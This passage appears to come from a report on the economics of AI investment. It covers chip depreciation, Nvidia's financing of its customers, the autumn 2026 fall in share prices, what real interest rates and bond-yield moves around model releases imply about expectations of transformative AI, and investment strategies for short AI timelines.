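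This evidence counts against chips having a useful life of two or three years, at least while computing is scarce. It is less useful for predicting what happens after a shortage. An old chip is worth running while customers are queuing, even though it uses more electricity per task, but its rental price could drop steeply once newer chips can meet demand. How long chips stay useful therefore depends on the same future demand that investors are trying to forecast.

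Depreciation will reduce profits even if servers do last six years. Suppose hyperscalers spend $100 billion on servers every year. Their suppliers' revenue stays flat, while the hyperscalers' depreciation climbs from $16.7 billion in the first year to $100 billion in the sixth. Total profits across the AI industry then fall unless customers pay more each year. Ben Snider, Goldman's chief US equity strategist, expects this effect to begin slowing earnings growth in 2027, as 吳 (2026) reports in *高盛：AI投資撐起半數美股獲利 明年動能恐消退*.

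### Suppliers that fund their customers

In September 2025 Nvidia said it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips (GamesBeat). Nvidia was to pay in stages, starting with $10 billion when OpenAI switched on its first gigawatt of computing. Jensen Huang had estimated that a gigawatt costs $50–60 billion to build, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. So for every $10 billion Nvidia put in, it could expect about $35 billion of sales. The plan later shrank, and Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026.

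Critics call such deals circular because the supplier's money comes back as revenue. The deals can raise the supplier's market value by much more than it invested. Nvidia keeps about 56 cents of each dollar of revenue as net profit, so $10 billion of sales to a customer it has funded adds $5.6 billion to its earnings. Investors who expect those sales to continue and pay 12 times earnings would value them at $68 billion.

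Suppliers in many industries finance their customers, and this is fine if the customer can sell what it makes. If OpenAI's users pay enough to cover its computing costs, Nvidia has helped a growing customer buy sooner and gained a stake in it. The deal inflates demand if OpenAI would not have bought the chips without Nvidia's money and cannot earn enough from them. Nvidia would then lose both the customer and the investment. This happened to the equipment maker Lucent, which lent billions of dollars during the dot-com boom to young telephone companies, many of which went bankrupt.

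Companies that own stakes in private AI developers can also record a profit when new investors buy in at a higher valuation, even if sales to customers haven't changed. S&P 500 earnings per share grew by 51% in the second quarter of 2026, according to 吳. *When will AI start boosting corporate earnings?* (2026) puts the growth at only 31% without income from private stakes. If the two figures are otherwise comparable, about two fifths of the growth came from those stakes. These gains recur only if valuations keep rising, and they turn into losses if valuations fall.

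Much of the money that the hyperscalers' own cash flow doesn't cover has to come from lenders. Morgan Stanley estimated in July 2025 that companies would spend $2.9 trillion on data centres from 2025 to 2028. The hyperscalers could pay $1.4 trillion of that from their cash flow, leaving $1.5 trillion for outside financing, including $800 billion from private credit funds, which lend to companies directly. Goldman now expects AI investment to total $2.9 trillion in 2026 and 2027 alone. The hyperscalers' profits have grown, but J.P. Morgan Asset Management reports that investment is absorbing their free cash flow and making them more reliant on expensive outside financing.

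Debt makes an earnings bubble more dangerous because companies that borrowed to build data centres have to pay interest while they wait for customers. The buyers most exposed to this risk are also becoming more important to Nvidia. Its sales to AI cloud companies, industry and other businesses grew by 195% in a year, compared with 110% for its data centre business as a whole.

### What investors doubted in autumn 2026

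The autumn decline in share prices hit AI suppliers hardest. Between the end of September and 10 November, chip shares lost 23% and power companies 11%, while hyperscalers lost 4% and software companies 1%, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management. In October, as technology shares fell, funds that hold health care companies or makers of household goods gained at least 7%. Analysts raised their forecasts of chip makers' earnings for the next twelve months by 9% over the six weeks to 10 November, so investors were evidently worried about something other than the next year's profits.

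UBS wrote that Wall Street was asking whether the AI investment cycle could still support profits in 2028, and Timna Tanners, an analyst at Wells Fargo, thought current spending plans would be hard to change before then. Goldman Sachs expects S&P 500 companies to earn $460 per share of the index in 2028, 8% below the consensus of $499, because it expects the boost from AI investment to fade and chip margins to narrow (东方财富网's *2028年是AI拐点？* (2026)).

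The whole index is exposed to that risk. Goldman Sachs' *The S&P 500 Is Forecast to Climb* (2026) attributes roughly half of S&P 500 earnings growth in 2026 and 2027 to companies that benefit from AI infrastructure spending, mainly chip makers. In Goldman's bad case, chip prices fall and S&P 500 earnings shrink by about 10%. A drop of that size is plausible, because if earnings grow by 30% in a year, losing half of that increase would leave them 12% lower.

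Other news pushed prices down at the same time. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, helped by voters' hostility to new data centres, and two days later investors sold AI shares around the world, as Yardeni (2026) describes in *GLOBAL MARKETS CALL*. Local opposition could delay construction and chip sales, so the election matters more for when AI profits arrive than for whether customers will pay for AI.

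Interest rates mattered too. In late October the Federal Reserve's rate was 3.75–4%, and markets expected an increase in December. Higher rates lower the present value of all shares, so they cannot alone explain why health care companies gained while chip makers fell. Higher rates also raise costs for companies that borrow to build data centres.

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November and returned on 23 November (Business Standard, *Nvidia's board made a U-turn on Jensen Huang*, 2026). *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) reports that he had admitted to an affair with a woman suspected of being a Chinese spy, and that congressional committees are investigating the affair and the suspected diversion of Nvidia's chips to China. The securities regulator has also begun an accounting inquiry, which is at an early stage (AFP, *Nvidia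 faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*, 2026). Its exact subject is unclear (Tangermann, *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for "Accounting Issues"*, 2026). If it concerns sales to customers that Nvidia has funded, it could change the company's reported profits.

The dates help separate these causes. Nvidia's shares had fallen about 11% in the weeks before the election week, and 21% by 6 November. Most of the 47.5% drop to 20 November came after that, as the scandal unfolded. When Huang returned, the shares jumped 31.5% in a day (CNA's *Jensen Huang’s stunning return as Nvidia CEO* (2026)), recovering about a third of the loss but remaining 31% below their October level. The earlier declines at Nvidia and other chip makers are better evidence of doubt about AI profits than the lowest price in November.

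Ma (2026) reports in *Wall Street's correction is over* that the S&P 500 rose 5.7% in the last full week of November and that Mike Wilson, Morgan Stanley's chief US equity strategist, declared the correction over. Wilson cites trading patterns and the solid earnings growth expected in 2027, and the sceptics hardly disagree with him about that year.

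## Do markets expect AI to transform the economy?

AI companies could earn everything their shareholders hope for without changing the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Some AI researchers expect transformative AI, meaning AI that causes either a change on that scale or human extinction, within a decade or two. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed using long-term real interest rates instead of share prices to find out whether investors expect either outcome. They published the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023 and later turned it into an academic paper.

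### Why either outcome should raise interest rates

People save so that they can spend later. Someone who expects to be far richer next year has little reason to save this year, and neither does someone who expects to be dead. If many people save less, borrowers have to offer more interest to attract the savings that remain. In its simplest form, the rule is:

real interest rate = impatience + (aversion to uneven consumption × expected growth) + yearly risk of extinction

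Impatience is how strongly people prefer spending now to spending next year if they are equally rich in both years. Aversion to uneven consumption measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. Economists often assume logarithmic utility, which sets this aversion at 1, so a person who consumes twice as much values an extra dollar half as much.

With logarithmic utility, impatience of 1% and certain growth of 2%, the one-year real rate is about 3.0%. If there is a 10% chance that growth will be 30% instead, expected growth rises to 4.8% and the rule gives 5.8%. The exact answer is lower, about 5.3%, because savers give more weight to the case where growth stays at 2%, since they would be poorer then and value their savings more. A 10% chance of extinction within the year would raise the rate much more, from 3.0% to about 14.5%.

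Chow and colleagues applied a version of this to a 2022 forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, which gave transformative AI a roughly 45% chance of arriving by 2043. They assumed it would have a 15% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise bring 30% growth a year. In their model, the 30-year real rate would then be 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI were impossible. A 50% chance by 2032 would add 6.5 percentage points. The actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%, so they concluded that investors were "decisively rejecting" transformative AI within ten years.

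By 31 March 2026 the 30-year rate was 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years, as Halperin noted in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). He still saw no sign that investors expected transformative AI. The model gives mixed support for his view. The rate almost matches the 2.8% for a world without transformative AI, but its rise since 2022 is about what the model would add for a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. Halperin thinks monetary policy and the fight against inflation probably caused the increase since the pandemic. Real rates can therefore be evidence against a high chance of transformative AI soon, but they cannot be used to tell a small chance from none.

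### Does expected growth move real rates?

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, tested the link between expected growth and real interest rates using professional forecasts of growth over the next ten years. Among countries with inflation-linked bonds, an extra percentage point of expected GDP growth went with a real rate about 0.6 points higher. When they compared changes over time in a larger sample of up to 89 countries, the average effect was 0.53 points. However, changes in expected growth accounted for at most a tenth of the changes in real rates.

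Applying these estimates to transformative AI is a big extrapolation, because no large economy in modern data has grown by anything like 30% a year. Even if each extra point of growth raised the real rate by 0.53 points, going from 2% growth to 30% would raise it by about 15 points. In the paper's data, real rates had never gone above 5%. The evidence on extinction is more indirect. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, for example, people saved more and invested more in education, which suggests that people who expect shorter lives save less.

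### Reasons why rates might not rise

Fear of losing a job makes people save more, which lowers interest rates. Suppose that everyone has a 20% chance of seeing their consumption halve and an 80% chance of seeing it rise by 25%, and that nobody can insure against the bad outcome. Average consumption growth is 10%. If everyone were certain to get that growth, the real interest rate would be 11.1%. With the risk, it is −2.9%. Chow and colleagues accept that uncertainty can have this effect, but reply that in standard models, personal risks lower interest rates without changing how rates respond to growth. That result assumes the risks stay the same as the economy grows, but AI that replaces workers would increase them.

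Caleb Maresca of New York University built a model in which AI automates most human labour. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate in the model falls to nearly zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. This is a serious problem for the interest-rate test, because mass automation is one of the main ways AI could transform the economy.

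The gains could also go to a few owners. Chow and colleagues reply that interest rates should still rise if wealthy investors expect to become much richer, because those investors have the most influence on asset prices. They add that growth of 30% a year could hardly happen without benefiting almost everyone. Their first argument assumes that the rich would spend their gains. Wealthy households tend to save a larger share of their income, so the economist Ricardo Caballero argues that an AI boom could increase the supply of savings and push interest rates down.

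Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can bring new goods as well as more of what people already buy. If people expect AI to soon produce a drug that adds thirty years of healthy life, they have a reason to save for it. Chow and colleagues concede that rates need not rise if new goods keep extra money valuable, but rates would still rise if people expected extinction.

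Another objection is that few investors trade on events decades away. Chow and colleagues reply that mispriced bonds would offer too much profit to ignore. If rates on Treasury bonds maturing in more than ten years rose by three percentage points, those bonds would lose about $1 trillion in value. They also cite the 461% rise in lithium producers' shares after the first hydrogen bomb tests were announced in 1954, although no public information showed that the bombs used lithium. That example is not very comparable, since buyers of lithium shares did not have to wait decades for their profit.

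Extinction is harder still to trade on, because nobody can collect on a bet that everyone will die. Someone who expects it can spend more now, but one person's spending barely moves interest rates. A comment on Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* also argues that no firm will pay an analyst to work out whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 10%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish reply that a bet on higher rates makes money if other investors become worried before the catastrophe. The bet fails only if the catastrophe comes too suddenly for markets to react. This is plausible for a slow crisis, but investors would still have little reason to study the risk of a sudden one.

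### What happens to bond yields when a new model comes out?

If investors take transformative AI seriously, news about AI should move bond prices. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examined US government bonds around 15 major model releases in 2023 and 2024. The median yield fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at most maturities, and yields were still lower three weeks later. Under the simple rule, yields should have risen if the releases made transformative AI seem closer.

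In July 2026, Andrews and Farboodi extended the study to 30 release dates from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. To see whether chance could explain the falls in yields, they compared them with yield changes around 5,000 sets of random dates. Falls this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time within 15 trading days on either side of a release, and 13% of the time within 30. Both figures allow for the number of bonds tested. The evidence for a short-run fall is therefore fairly convincing, but the evidence that it lasts is weaker.

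They then sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases when forecasters moved their expected date for general AI closer, and did not change significantly around the other 13. This makes it less likely that the whole result is a coincidence of dates.

If the simple rule is right, each release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the reduction in expected growth would total 1.5 points a year, most of the growth in a rich economy. Andrews and Farboodi find these figures surprisingly large and consider other explanations, including the models of Maresca and Caballero.

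Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that growth from AI would improve the government's finances, making its bonds safer. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* gives the same explanation, along with precautionary saving. But the cost of insuring against a US government default showed no clear pattern around the releases, which counts against the fiscal explanation. Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's shares showed a lasting response. This is some evidence against any explanation in which AI news lowers yields by making shareholders richer, though share prices vary so much that a modest effect would be hard to detect.

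Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) adds releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Yields rose around those releases and fell around releases of closed models. One possible reason is that open models spread the gains more widely, so more people expect to be richer and therefore save less.

Companies' investment plans suggest more optimism about growth. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, start from the $380 billion that the five largest US technology companies invested in 2025 and a forecast that this would roughly double in 2026. They argue that the companies risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match. According to Andrews and Farboodi, Wachter and Wachter's model implies high but very uncertain expectations of GDP growth. Bond investors may not share these expectations, which are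 those of the managers who build data centres.

### Why did real yields rise in 2026?

Ten-year inflation-linked Treasury bonds (TIPS) yielded 2.95% above inflation in early December 2026 (Lange, 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). In July, the Treasury sold ten-year TIPS at a yield of 2.438%, already the highest at such an auction since 2008 (Eastmoney, 2026, *美国10年期TIPS中标收益率创2008年以来新高*).

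Higher expected inflation explains little of this rise in yields. In September, *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) showed that most of the rise in ten-year yields since late February was in real yields. The inflation rate implied by bond prices was only slightly higher in mid-October than at the end of 2025. In three models of Treasury yields compared by the economist Tom Lawler, higher expected short-term interest rates account for much of the 2026 rise, as reported in *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (EconoTimes, 2026).

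Central bank policy could still explain most of the rise. When the Federal Reserve fights inflation, it raises short-term rates by more than inflation has risen, and investors who expect this to continue demand higher real yields on long-term bonds. EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026) reports an ordinary ten-year yield of 5.07% and a two-year yield of 4.86% in early December. If investors mainly expected AI to transform the economy in the 2030s, the ten-year yield should be much further above the two-year yield.

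The timing also suggests that AI optimism wasn't the cause. EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026) reports a jump in the ten-year real yield from 2.63% to 2.92% between 6 and 16 November, while AI shares were falling. AI may still have contributed through corporate borrowing. Halperin thinks that companies' borrowing to build data centres is probably already pushing rates up, which requires only that the companies expect good profits.

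Nobody has separated these causes precisely, but attributing the whole rise in real yields to expected growth gives a rough upper limit. The ten-year real yield has risen by 1.35 percentage points since the end of 2022, so investors would have raised their growth forecasts by 1.35 points a year under logarithmic utility, or by about 2.5 points using the 0.53 estimate. Goldman Sachs' forecast of a 15% productivity gain over ten years works out at 1.4 points a year. The rise in yields is therefore consistent with the boom Goldman expects, but not with a high chance of 30% growth within the decade, unless one of the objections above is correct. Halperin says 5% growth would be hard to detect in interest rates.

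### Why AI shares can be expensive anyway

Shares in AI companies can be worth trillions of dollars more than in 2022 even if AI doesn't make the economy grow faster. AI could be an ordinary but very profitable technology whose profits come at the expense of other companies or workers.

Transformative AI might not raise share prices. Faster growth increases future profits, but it also increases the discount rate. For example, a stake that pays $50 billion next year, with payouts growing by 3% a year and a discount rate of 8%, is worth $1 trillion. If growth throughout the economy, including these payouts, speeds up by one percentage point, the effect on the stake's value depends on people's aversion to uneven consumption. With an aversion of 1 (logarithmic utility), the discount rate also rises by one point and the stake is still worth $1 trillion. With an aversion of 2, the discount rate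 rises by two points and the stake falls to $833 billion. AI companies could still gain if their profits grew much faster than the economy.

Chow and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that share prices show whether investors expect transformative AI. Shares are worthless if everyone dies, so fear of extinction would push prices down while hopes of growth pushed them up. The company that builds transformative AI may also be privately held, and a government might seize it. High AI share prices are therefore good evidence that investors expect large profits, but poor evidence of whether they expect AI to transform the economy or cause extinction.

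### Investing for short timelines

People on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum who expect transformative AI soon have debated what to do with their savings. If they are right and most investors are not, some assets must be mispriced.

Buying AI shares is the simplest bet. Call options, which give their owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a certain date, can return more on a smaller stake. Suppose a share costs $100 and an option to buy it for $200 within two years costs $5. If the share reaches $300 within that time, the option pays $100, or twenty times its cost. If the share only doubles, or triples only after the option expires, the buyer loses the whole $5. Options therefore suit people who are confident about both when AI will arrive and how much it will matter.

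Chow and colleagues preferred to bet on rising real rates by selling long-term government bonds short (borrowing and selling them, then hoping to buy them back at a lower price). A three-percentage-point rise in rates would cut the price of a fund of long-dated TIPS by about 60%. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has said publicly that he made this kind of bet. The rise in the 30-year real rate from 1.6% to 2.75% would have lowered such a fund's price by about 23%, though short sellers would also have had to pay interest and inflation adjustments. But Halperin attributes most of that rise to monetary policy, so someone could have made money on this bet without being right about AI.

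Borrowing long-term at a fixed rate can pay off even if other investors never change their minds. Someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year and borrows $10 without interest expects to repay only $5 on average. Chow and colleagues suggested that philanthropists could spend the borrowed money on AI safety. But private borrowers pay higher interest rates than the government, and anyone who borrows heavily and turns out to be wrong still has to repay the debt.

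One objection to all of these bets is that money may matter less to investors if AI makes them much richer. Under logarithmic utility, an extra dollar is worth a tenth as much to someone who has become ten times richer, so an investment that grows tenfold in that world is worth no more to its owner than the original stake is today. But people who expect to lose their wages to AI will need money most if AI succeeds, so for them AI shares are a kind of insurance. This is a better reason to own some than the hope of beating the market, because it applies even if the shares are fairly priced.

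AI shares work as insurance only if their holders receive the gains. Governments could tax those gains heavily or nationalise the leading companies, and private AI developers could capture profits that never reach holders of listed shares. Spreading money across chip makers, cloud companies and power suppliers reduces the risk of profits going to private developers, but not the risk of heavy taxes or nationalisation.

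Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who commented on a draft of the 2023 forum post, has made the best-known bet of this kind. His 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* argued that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. By mid-2025 his hedge fund of the same name managed more than $1.5 billion. It had bought shares in chip, infrastructure and power companies, and placed smaller bets against industries that AI might leave behind. US fund managers' mandatory quarterly filings list shares and options but not short sales, so outsiders see only part of the strategy. The fund's main holdings could pay off as soon as spending on AI rises, long before anyone knows whether AI will transform the economy. They could also lose value if that spending pauses, and chip and power stocks fell much further than the hyperscalers in autumn 2026.
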